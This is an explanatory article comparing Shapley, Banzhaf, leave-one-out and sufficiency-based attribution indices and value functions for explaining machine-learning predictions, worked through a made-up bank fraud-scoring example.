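# Choosing a Shapley-style index to explain a machine-learning model: single features, feature groups and evidence channels

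## Features as players in a game

Feature attribution methods explain the outputs of machine-learning models. A model computes an output from a set of inputs, called features. A bank's fraud model, for instance, may use the size of a payment and some facts about the login behind it to compute a score for how suspicious the payment looks. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its part in that score. Analysts use these numbers to rank features, decide which ones a model could do without, look for biases and justify individual decisions.

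Many attribution methods use cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players can divide what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley published the best-known division rule in 1953, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later applied it to individual predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recount that this method gives each feature value a contribution, and that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's expected output and its actual prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 SHAP method uses the same rule, and many practitioners first encounter the rule under that name. Other division rules can give a different answer about which feature matters most.

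### From a prediction to a game

Take a payment that a bank's model has flagged as a possible account takeover, in which a thief logs in as the customer. The model had four warning signals to go on. The transaction amount (A) is unusually large. The other three signals concern the login: its location does not match the customer's usual one (L), it comes from a foreign IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection (P), and it runs through a VPN, a service that hides where a user really is (V). With all four signals the model gives the payment a score of 60. To find out what each signal did, an analyst works out what the score would have been with only some of them:

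| Signals the model has | Number of such sets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 10 |
| one or more of L, P and V, without A | 7 | 20 |
| A and at least one of L, P and V | 7 | 60 |

This fraud example simplifies a case that Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built in *Dimensions of Power* with a small classifier and synthetic data. The numbers here are made up and round enough to check by hand. Two patterns in the table determine all the scores. The login signals are redundant, since any one of them adds as much as all three together. The amount and the login evidence reinforce each other: separately they are worth 10 and 20, but together they bring the score to 60, which is 30 more than the sum.

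In cooperative game theory, each signal is a *player*, a unit that receives a score. A *coalition* is a set of players that count as present while all the others count as absent. Four players form 2⁴ = 16 coalitions, from the empty one (∅) to the full coalition, N. The *value function* v gives each coalition S a number v(S). The table above lists these values, such as v({L, P}) = 20 and v({A, V}) = 60. The players and the value function together make up the *game*. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in v when the player joins it. An *index*, also called a power index or game value, is a rule that turns all the values v(S) into scores.

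"Player" and "join" are metaphors here, and a signal "joins" when the model can use it. A marginal contribution can also be negative. If the bank's model also used the fact that the customer has had the same device for years, adding that fact would probably lower the fraud score.

By convention, v(∅) = 0. Real models seldom output zero without information about a case, so the analyst subtracts the starting level and explains the difference. If a model gives an average payment a score of 5 and this one a score of 65, the analyst has 60 points to explain.

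The value function poses a harder problem because the bank's model requires all four inputs and cannot run on L and P alone. The analyst has to choose what to substitute for the missing signals, such as an average over past transactions, and different choices produce different games.

The players can also be chosen in different ways. In the fraud example, they are the feature values of one transaction, and v is the model's output for it. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, by Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, calls this the universal explainability game because it works for any model that outputs a single number. The paper also lists games in which the players are neurons, training examples, or models that vote in an ensemble. The same features can also be players in a different game. If v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on only the features in S, the scores measure how useful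 each feature is for prediction across a dataset, and they may differ from the scores for any one transaction.

### The Shapley value

L's marginal contribution is 20 to the empty coalition, 60 − 10 = 50 to {A}, and zero to {P}. Giving L a single score therefore requires a rule for weighting these cases. The leave-one-out score uses only the case in which all the other players are already present. The Shapley value is a weighted average over every case, defined by its choice of weights.

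Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. The random process is simple. Put the n players in a line, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time from the front. Each player's score is its average marginal contribution at the moment of joining:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

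Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of player i, R runs over all n! orders of the players, and Pᵢᴿ is the set of players that come before i in R.

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so one can collect them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right] \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. The members of S can come in any of |S|! orders, followed by i and then the remaining n − |S| − 1 players in any order. For L and the coalition {A}, the orders are A, L, P, V and A, L, V, P, which are 2 of the 24 and give that coalition a weight of 1/12. The empty coalition precedes L in the 6 orders that begin with L, so its weight is 1/4. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, write the weight in a form that can be read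 as drawing the coalition's size first, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then drawing one coalition of that size. With four players, the empty coalition therefore has the same weight as all three one-player coalitions together.

In the fraud example everything turns on when A joins. A comes first in a quarter of the orders, 6 of the 24, and then lifts the score from 0 to 10. In the other 18 orders at least one login signal is already there, and A lifts the score from 20 to 60. Its Shapley value is

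¼ × 10 + ¾ × 40 = 2.5 + 30 = 32.5.

In each order, only the earliest of the three login signals changes the score, because the later two are redundant. In the quarter of orders where A comes first, that signal raises the score from 10 to 60, a contribution of 50. In the rest, it contributes 20. The average is ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 20 = 27.5. Each of the three is equally likely to be the earliest, whether or not A comes first, so each gets a third of 27.5, or about 9.17.

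The coalition formula gives the same result for L. L's marginal contribution to any coalition containing P or V is zero, so only two terms remain. Joining the empty coalition contributes ¼ × 20 and joining {A} contributes 1/12 × 50, for a total of 5 + 4.17 = 9.17. The four scores add up to 32.5 + 3 × 9.17 = 60, the full score of the transaction.

### Four axioms and one index

The scores always add up to the full value. This is the first of four properties, usually called axioms, and the Shapley value is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies all four.

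*Efficiency* requires the scores to sum to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) if the empty coalition has a nonzero value. The Shapley value has this property because the marginal contributions in any order add up to that total. In the order P, A, L, V they are 20, 40, 0 and 0; in A, V, L, P they are 10, 50, 0 and 0. The contributions sum to 60 points in every order, so their averages over all orders also sum to 60.

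*Symmetry* requires that two players receive equal scores if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. L, P and V are interchangeable in this sense.

*Null player* requires a score of zero for a player that never changes the value of any coalition. If the model also received the customer's account number and ignored it, the account number would score zero. But a player that scores zero is not always a null player. Naudot and colleagues give a game with three features in which v is 1 for {x₁} and for {x₂, x₃} and 0 for every other coalition. Feature x₁ adds 1 when it joins the empty coalition and subtracts 1 when it joins {x₂, x₃}. These effects have equal weight and cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of zero. So do x₂ and x₃, although all three features affect v. This cannot happen in the fraud example, because no signal ever lowers the score.

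Two games with the same players can be added by summing each coalition's values. *Additivity* requires each player's score in the combined game to be the sum of its scores in the original two. If a model adds the outputs of two sub-models, an analyst can therefore explain each sub-model separately and add the scores, provided both explanations treat absent features in the same way.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one index satisfies these conditions in every game, and the formulas above compute it. His 1967 summary lists only symmetry, efficiency and additivity, whereas machine-learning surveys state the null-player condition separately. That condition is needed here because a rule that ignored the signals' behaviour and gave each of them a quarter of the total, 15 points, would satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity as worded here. Dropping symmetry allows another family of rules.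 For example, a rule could credit each player with its marginal contribution in the fixed order A, L, P, V. This gives 10, 50, 0 and 0, which makes L look decisive and V worthless, though the model treats them alike. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally and does not satisfy efficiency in general.

Sarpong and Commey sketch a proof of uniqueness that is short enough to follow on the fraud example and also shows where A's high score comes from. It starts with simple games in which a coalition is worth a fixed amount c if it contains every member of a chosen set T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are null players and score zero, while those inside T are symmetric and by efficiency must share c equally. Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of these simple games, some with negative amounts, so additivity determines its scores.

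The fraud example splits into three pieces:

- 10 points whenever A is present. L, P and V are null players in this piece, so A gets all 10.
- 20 points whenever at least one login signal is present. A is a null player, and L, P and V share the 20 points equally, at 6.67 each.
- 30 points whenever A and at least one login signal are present. This is the bonus for the combination.

Symmetry alone cannot divide the bonus, since A's role in it differs from that of the login signals, so the bonus must be split further into the simple games of the proof. The pairs {A, L}, {A, P} and {A, V} carry +30 each. That counts the bonus too often when several login signals are present, so the three sets of A and two login signals carry −30 each, and the set of all four players carries +30. A's share is ½ in each pair, ⅓ in each set of three and ¼ in the full set, so it gets 30 × (3/2 − 3/3 + 1/4) = 22.5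 points. The remaining 7.5 points are split equally among the login signals, 2.5 each. The totals are 10 + 22.5 = 32.5 for A and 6.67 + 2.5 = 9.17 for each login signal, as before.

That third piece has the same structure as an economic example in Shapley's 1967 paper. Some traders own a left glove, others own a right glove, and only a complete pair can be sold, for a dollar. If one trader has the only left glove and three have right gloves, the first trader's Shapley value is 75 cents and each of the others' is about 8 cents. Shapley remarks that the value favours the short side of the market. In the fraud example the amount is on the short side, because nothing can replace it, while each login signal has two substitutes. This is why A's Shapley value is about three and a half times L's, even though L alone brings the score to 20 and A alone only to 10.

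### What the axioms leave open

Arguments for Shapley-based explanations rely heavily on uniqueness theorems, perhaps too heavily. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the axioms govern only the step from coalition values to scores. The axioms don't constrain the value function that produces the coalition values, and no index can repair a badly chosen one. Of the four axioms, Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the one that matters for explanation, because it makes the scores add up to the quantity the analyst set out to explain, here 60 points. But the fixed-order rule above is efficient too. Efficiency rules out some indices but still leaves alternatives to the Shapley value, and Il Idrissi and colleagues want analysts to choose among them according to the purpose at hand.

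The original setting gives another reason for caution. Shapley's 1967 definition takes v(S) to be what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and assumes that the members measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely among themselves. Fair division makes sense under those conditions, but a feature such as a VPN signal has no claim to a fair share. The averaging still applies in machine learning, and the axioms still hold as mathematical statements, but each axiom now has to be justified by what the reader of an explanation wants to know. Rozemberczki and colleagues raise a related worry when they ask whether a data point with twice the Shapley value of another is twice as valuable. The corresponding inference fails in the fraud example, because the ratio of three and a half between A and L reflects L's substitutes as well as the strength of the evidence.

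The bank might want to know which single signal matters most. The Shapley value ranks A first, and removing A from the full set cuts the score from 60 to 20. Removing L changes nothing, because P and V remain, although L has a Shapley value of 9.17. Whether 9.17 or zero describes L better depends on what the bank intends to do with the answer.

Someone reviewing the bank's login checks would care more about the total contribution of the login evidence. Three correct figures measure different aspects of that contribution. The three Shapley values sum to 27.5, the login signals bring the score to 20 on their own, and removing them lowers the score from 60 to 10, a loss of 50.

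The bank may also want to know how L, P and V should share the credit within their own channel. All three describe the circumstances of one login, but the Shapley value did not account for this. It gave orders in which A arrives between two login signals the same weight as orders in which the three login signals arrive together. The bank may also wonder how many signals it takes for the model's score to become high. One signal never brings the score above 20. Two can bring it to 60, but only if one of them is the amount, and the Shapley values of 32.5, 9.17, 9.17 and 9.17 do not show this.

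In a 2026 preprint from Umeå University, Naudot and colleagues sort indices by whether they concern a single player, a set of players or only the number of players present.

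## What it means for a feature to be absent

Naudot and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of v(S) open, since an index works with any set of coalition values. An analyst with a real model must define it by choosing what replaces the missing signals, and that choice can determine which signal ranks highest even before the analyst picks an index.

### Three value functions

Write x for the case to be explained, x_S for its values on the features in S, and S̄ for the absent features. X stands for a random case from the data. The simplest option replaces absent features with fixed reference values x′, such as zeros or population averages. This is the *baseline* value function:

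$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Replacing absent features with their values in a baseline x′ takes one model call per coalition, and the scores explain the difference between f(x) and f(x′). Sarpong and Commey show how much the scores depend on x′, using the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of ½, because neither raises the product without the other. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

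The *marginal* value function averages over many references. The analyst holds the features in S at their actual values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

"Marginal" refers to the distribution of the absent features on their own, not to marginal contributions. Many papers say "interventional" instead, because the analyst sets some inputs by hand, regardless of the values the other inputs would normally take alongside them.

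The *conditional* or observational value function averages only over cases that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The conditional value function gives the best guess at the output for someone who knows only x_S. Suppose payments from a foreign IP address (P) usually come through a VPN (V). Under the conditional value function, knowing P makes V likely, which raises the expected score in addition to P's own effect. Under the marginal value function, V stays as rare as it is among all payments.

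The marginal and conditional averages are equal if the features are independent, but otherwise they generally differ. The marginal value function describes how the model's output responds when someone changes the inputs, including to combinations that never occur. The conditional value function describes the model together with the dependence among features in the data.

Software obscures this distinction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) tabulates what each method claims to compute and what its algorithm estimates. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes that features are independent and so estimates the marginal one. TreeSHAP, the version for models made of decision trees, comes in both forms. Two analysts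 can therefore both report "SHAP values" that were computed from different value functions.

### An exact copy

The difference is easiest to see with two inputs where X₁ is an exact copy of X₂. The model is f = X₂ and does not use X₁. In the case being explained, both inputs equal 10, while each has a mean of 0 across the data.

| Coalition | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
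| {X₁} | 0 | 10 |
| {X₂} | 10 | 10 |
| {X₁, X₂} | 10 | 10 |

The marginal and conditional games differ only in the second row. When X₁ alone is present, the marginal calculation averages X₂ over the whole population and gets 0. The conditional calculation gets 10, because X₁ = 10 implies X₂ = 10. In the marginal game X₁ is a null player, so the Shapley values are 0 for X₁ and 10 for X₂. In the conditional game, whichever feature joins first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 5.

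Researchers disagree about whether X₁ deserves those 5 points, a dispute Kumar and colleagues call the indirect influence debate. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model never uses, but Philip Adler and colleagues argue that a feature's influence includes whatever the other features reveal about it. Their position makes sense for redlining, in which a lender turns down certain neighbourhoods and so excludes a racial group without recording race. An auditor who gave race a score of zero because the model has no such input would miss this exclusion. But an engineer who wants to know which input the model uses needs the scores of 0 and 10 instead.

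The fraud example has the same ambiguity, and there it changes the ranking. Its table fits a model that checks all three login signals. It also fits a model that reads only A and P, if L, P and V always occur together in the bank's data, the amount is independent of them, and the analyst used the conditional value function. L alone then brings the expected score to 20 because it implies P. For the same model, the marginal value function makes L and V null players. A adds 10 if it joins before P and 40 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 25 and P's is 35. The amount ranks first in the conditional game, with 32.5 against 9.17 for each login signal, and second in the marginal game.

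### Does the value function matter more than the index?

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the value function the most significant decision in feature attribution and the index a less crucial one. They support this with the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. With the conditional value function, the Shapley value of the first input is

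$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2 - x_2^2 - 1\right)$$

and φ₂ is the same with the two inputs swapped. The ρ term comes entirely from the data, since the model contains no correlation.

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the output is 5. With ρ = 0 the scores are 3 and 2. With ρ = 0.9 they become 4.35 and −0.25, so x₂ has a negative score although the output at this point rises with x₂. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 2 expects x₂ to be about 1.8 and the output to be 7.4. Learning that x₂ is only 1 lowers the estimate to 5, a contribution of −2.4. For someone who learns x₂ first, the estimate rises from 0.9 to 2.8, a contribution of 1.9. The average of the two contributions is −0.25, which is a sensible summary of how learning x₂ changes the estimate but is misleading as a description of how the formula uses x₂.

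Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a value function that removes the ρ term. They treat the conditional expectation as a projection of the model onto the functions of x_S, and tilt that projection to account for the dependence between the inputs. The scores become x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and x₂ + x₁x₂/2, which equal 3 and 2 whatever the correlation. A baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores here, so the example supports choosing v carefully more than it supports this particular construction.

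How much the choice of index matters depends on the game. In the marginal version of the copy example, X₁ never changes v, so every rule that averages a feature's contributions over the orders in which features join gives X₁ zero. In the conditional version, such a rule can give X₁ anything from 0 to 10, depending on how often it puts X₁ first. The Shapley value gives each feature 5, but this split depends on the index as much as on the value function.

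Another example from the same paper supports the same conclusion. The model is f = X₁ + X₂, and it ignores a third feature, X₃, which has correlation ρ with X₁. The value function v(S) is the share of the output's variance that the features in S explain, as is common in sensitivity analysis. The Shapley value of X₃ is ρ²/4, about 0.20 at ρ = 0.9, compared with 0.30 for X₁. Herin and colleagues' proportional marginal effects, a 2024 index that divides the total in proportion to what is lost without each feature, give 0.5 each to X₁ and X₂ and 0 to X₃. Both calculations use the same value function. Il Idrissi and colleagues write that an index cannot correct a poorly chosen value function, but proportional marginal effects do remove credit that they regard as spurious.

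Efficiency, which they regard as critical, does not settle any of these cases. Both sets of scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ add up to 1, and both sets in the copy example add up to 10. The claim that the value function matters more still holds in a narrower sense, because the value function determines which features can receive any credit, and the index assigns credit within those limits.

### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

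Kumar and colleagues think that neither the marginal nor the conditional value function is satisfactory, and describe the choice between them as a catch-22.

The marginal value function feeds the model inputs that cannot occur. In one example dataset, a third feature, X₃, is the product of X₁ and X₂. To evaluate the coalition {X₁, X₂}, the analyst keeps both values and draws X₃ at random, so X₃ almost never equals the product. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the scores. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but not for the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

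The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of the distribution of the absent features for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions of d features. The explanation therefore depends heavily on a second model, which describes the data. The scores also depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst includes. In the fraud example, when the model reads only the amount and the foreign IP address (P), and these are the only players, the amount gets 25 points and the IP address 35. Adding L, which always agrees with P, gives the amount 30 and each login signal 15. Adding V as well gives the amount 32.5 and each login signal 9.17. The amount moves from second place to first, although the model and its predictions stay the same, because the bank recorded the same fact more than once. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could give different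 results in this way if one of them counts a harmless-looking duplicate of a sensitive feature as a separate player. Treating dependent features as a single player, or adding causes to the coalition before their effects, can prevent this, but both remedies require knowledge that the model does not supply.

Other objections are to the averaging and would apply even if the value function were perfect. If a model multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero, every incomplete coalition has an expected output of zero, so the Shapley value gives each feature f(x)/d. With two inputs, 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5. Kumar and colleagues call such scores uninformative. That seems too harsh, since the equal scores reflect the fact that doubling either input doubles the output. But they would mislead someone deciding which input to change, because adding 1 to the smaller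 input raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by 0.1.

A large positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, either. In the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. That output is the model's maximum, so any change to x would lower it.

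Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's review of that research found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than some specific alternative. Shapley values compare a prediction with the average output, which may not correspond to any possible case. People also select among causes. If a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature, and either of two mutations is enough to make it susceptible, they prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was needed. In the fraud example, the amount corresponds to the temperature and the login signals to the mutations. The Shapley value ranks the amount first but also divides credit among the login signals, which such an explanation would leave out. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents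 and used it anyway to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Features that belong to no reason

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compared Shapley scores with a logical notion of relevance. A set of features S is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever values the others take:

$$\text{for every input } y: \quad y_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f(x)$$

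A *minimal sufficient reason*, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose a classifier blocks a payment (output 1) if the customer has reported the card stolen or if the device is unknown. A payment arrives from a known device on a card reported stolen. The only minimal sufficient reason for blocking it is the stolen-card report. The known device is irrelevant because fixing it alone doesn't determine the output, and the report is enough to block the payment whatever the device.

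Now let the four combinations of card and device be equally likely. The average output is ¾, because three of the four lead to a block. Knowing about the stolen card raises it to 1, and knowing only about the device lowers it to ½. The Shapley values are

- stolen card: ½ × (1 − ¾) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ⅜
- known device: ½ × (½ − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −⅛

The card used for this payment has been reported stolen, but the device still gets a non-zero score because it affects the average output over cases with no such report.

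A negative score for the device is easy to defend, because a known device does count against blocking. A model from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, is harder to accept. It has two binary inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is ¾. Learning x₁ first raises this average by ¼. Learning x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and learning x₁ then lowers it by ¼. The two contributions of x₁ cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ gets ¼. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a classifier with three features and four numbered classes in which the only relevant feature also scores 0, and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083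 and −0.5.

The inputs are independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions coincide and switching between them does not help here. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ scores ½ and the irrelevant feature x₂ still scores higher, at 1.

The objection depends on what counts as influence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) applies that promise to irrelevant features, which are never necessary either to keep the prediction or to change it. The Shapley value guarantees zero only for features that never change v, and x₂ does change the average. Both statements are correct, but they concern different quantities. For a customer who wants to know what settled the decision, relevance is the better standard, and a score of zero for x₁ is clearly wrong. Marques-Silva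 and colleagues explain that they constructed the examples to produce wrong scores, by choosing outputs in parts of the input space far from the case being explained. The examples prove that Shapley scores can mislead in this way, but they don't show how often they do.

### A value function built on sufficiency

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang directed their criticism at Shapley values as such. In 2024 Létoffé and co-authors put the blame solely on the value function, and Marques-Silva and colleagues built on that diagnosis in 2025, keeping the Shapley rule. The new value function is

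$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the two-input model, {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} have value 1, and the other coalitions have value 0. The Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which meets the objection. In general, adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so no contribution is negative. Contributions therefore cannot cancel, and a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

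The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters by turning a losing coalition into a winning one. It is also close to Shapley's definition of v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of, whatever the other players do. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) adds a practical advantage for classifiers. The scores depend only on whether the prediction stays the same, so renumbering the classes does not change them, whereas it can change scores based on averaging class labels such as 0, 1, 4 and 7.

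The drawback is that v no longer measures how much anything changed. With a threshold of 50 points in the fraud example, a coalition worth 20 counts the same as one worth 0. The known device's evidence against blocking also disappears. For models with numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how much an output can change and still count as the same prediction.

The question that divides the marginal from the conditional value function also arises under the new definition. Sufficiency requires a guarantee over "every input", so someone has to specify which inputs count. In the copy example, if X₁ and X₂ may take any combination of values, only X₂ guarantees the output, so X₁ scores 0 and X₂ scores 1. If only inputs with X₁ = X₂ count, either feature suffices and each scores ½.

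Checking sufficiency for a complex model over its whole input space is too slow in practice, so Marques-Silva and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample. They gave nuSHAP and the SHAP tool the same samples and scored how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris dataset, which has four features, and 0.70 on a six-feature dataset. It fell to 0.05 on a dataset with 85 features and to zero on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues interpret these results as essentially no correlation, which fits the datasets with many features but not those with few. Because the tools score different games, an analyst cannot use the disagreement to determine which of them is right.

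### Counting minimal reasons

Some indices dispense with marginal contributions and work directly from the list of minimal sufficient reasons. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, adapted two of them from the study of voting power and a third from work on causal responsibility:

- The *Holler-Packel index* of a feature is the number of minimal reasons that contain it.
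- The *Deegan-Packel index* also counts those reasons, but gives a reason with k features a weight of 1/k.
- The *responsibility index* is 1/k for the smallest reason that contains the feature.

Their example is a lender that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal reasons for approval: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. If the lender states only the first, the applicant cannot tell that their credit score alone would have been enough.

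In the fraud example, suppose the bank blocks a payment at 50 points or more, and the first section's table gives each coalition's score with all missing signals switched off. No signal lowers the score, so a coalition is sufficient exactly when its score in the table is at least 50. The minimal reasons are {A, L}, {A, P} and {A, V}.

| Index | A | L, P, V (each) | Age, purpose (each) | Credit, balance (each) |
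|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the sufficiency game | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

All four rows use the same facts about sufficiency. The Holler-Packel index gives the applicant's age and credit score the same value, since each appears in one reason, although the credit score is sufficient on its own. The responsibility index gives the amount and each login signal the same value, because each belongs to a reason of size two. The Deegan-Packel index depends on both the number and the size of the reasons, as *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) observes. The Shapley value weights the amount more heavily, by nine to one, because once one login signal is present, the others add nothing.

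These indices suit someone who has to justify a decision and wants to know how often a feature appears in a complete justification, or how short that justification can be. They do not divide up the model's output. Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of minimal reasons, which is three for both the blocked payment and the loan but can differ in other cases. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* proves that no index can satisfy the Deegan-Packel axioms and have a fixed total.

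Biradar and colleagues also tested their indices on attacks that fool SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a case. They report that the indices exposed biases that both methods missed. They attribute this weakness to the methods' reliance on the model's output for a small fraction of possible inputs, which lets a dishonest developer prepare for those inputs. Minimal reasons come from the structure of the model and cover the whole input space, but computing them is intractable for most common types of model and requires specialised solvers. A tool that checks sufficiency on a sample loses this protection, because the check will miss the bias if the sample consists of the artificial inputs on which a rigged model's outputs look unbiased.

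## Scores for single features: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf

The value function fixes a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition. The leave-one-out score, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are weighted averages of these contributions and differ only in the weights. In the fraud example, the transaction amount (A) can join eight coalitions of login signals. It adds 10 points to the empty coalition and 40 to each of the other seven. The location mismatch (L) adds 20 points to the empty coalition, 50 to {A}, and nothing to the other six, all of which contain the foreign IP address (P) or the VPN (V).

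### Three weightings

The leave-one-out score uses a single marginal contribution, the one to the coalition of all the other players:

$$\gamma_i(v) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Banzhaf value is the plain average over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players:

$$\beta_i(v) = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{2^{n-1}}$$

The Shapley formula has the same terms, but its weights depend on the size of S. With four players the weights are as follows, next to the average contributions of A and L at each size:

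| Size of S | Number of coalitions | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each | Leave-one-out weight of each | A adds on average | L adds on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 | 40 | 16.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

A's Banzhaf value is ⅛ × 10 + ⅞ × 40 = 36.25, and L's is ⅛ × 20 + ⅛ × 50 = 8.75. The three indices give

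| Index | A | L, P, V (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley | 32.5 | 9.17 | 60 |
| Banzhaf | 36.25 | 8.75 | 62.5 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the payment's score of 60. A scores higher under Banzhaf than under Shapley because its one weak contribution, to the empty coalition, counts half as much. L's 20 points for joining the empty coalition also count half as much, but its 50 points for joining {A} count one and a half times as much, so the two changes nearly offset each other.

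The weights differ more in larger games. With 21 players, coalitions of 7 to 13 other players get a third of the total weight under Shapley and 88 per cent under Banzhaf. The empty coalition gets a weight of 1/21 under Shapley and less than one in a million under Banzhaf, so what a feature does on its own hardly affects its Banzhaf value.

### When redundant signals score zero

L, P and V each get a leave-one-out score of zero because the other two remain when one is removed. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, describe the same problem with a loan. A model turns down an applicant with a low income and a high debt, and changing only one of these would not reverse the decision. They consider it unreasonable to conclude that neither had an effect. If v is 1 for a refusal and either low income or high debt is enough to cause one, each feature has a leave-one-out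 score of 0 but Shapley and Banzhaf values of ½.

Whether the zeros are wrong depends on the question. An applicant who asks which single change would have secured the loan should hear that none would. If the bank's VPN lookup fails for an hour, V's leave-one-out score of zero is exactly the effect on this payment, whose score stays at 60. For this reason, Naudot and colleagues suggest the leave-one-out score for direct decisions about individual features. But the bank would be wrong to add the three zeros together and switch off all the login checks, because the payment's score would then fall to 10. Each zero holds only while everything else stays in place, so the bank has to recompute the leave-one-out scores after every removal.

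Leave-one-out scores err in the opposite direction when features are useful only in combination. Suppose v is 1 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them lowers v from 1 to 0, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1. The scores add up to 3, which is three times the value of the full coalition.

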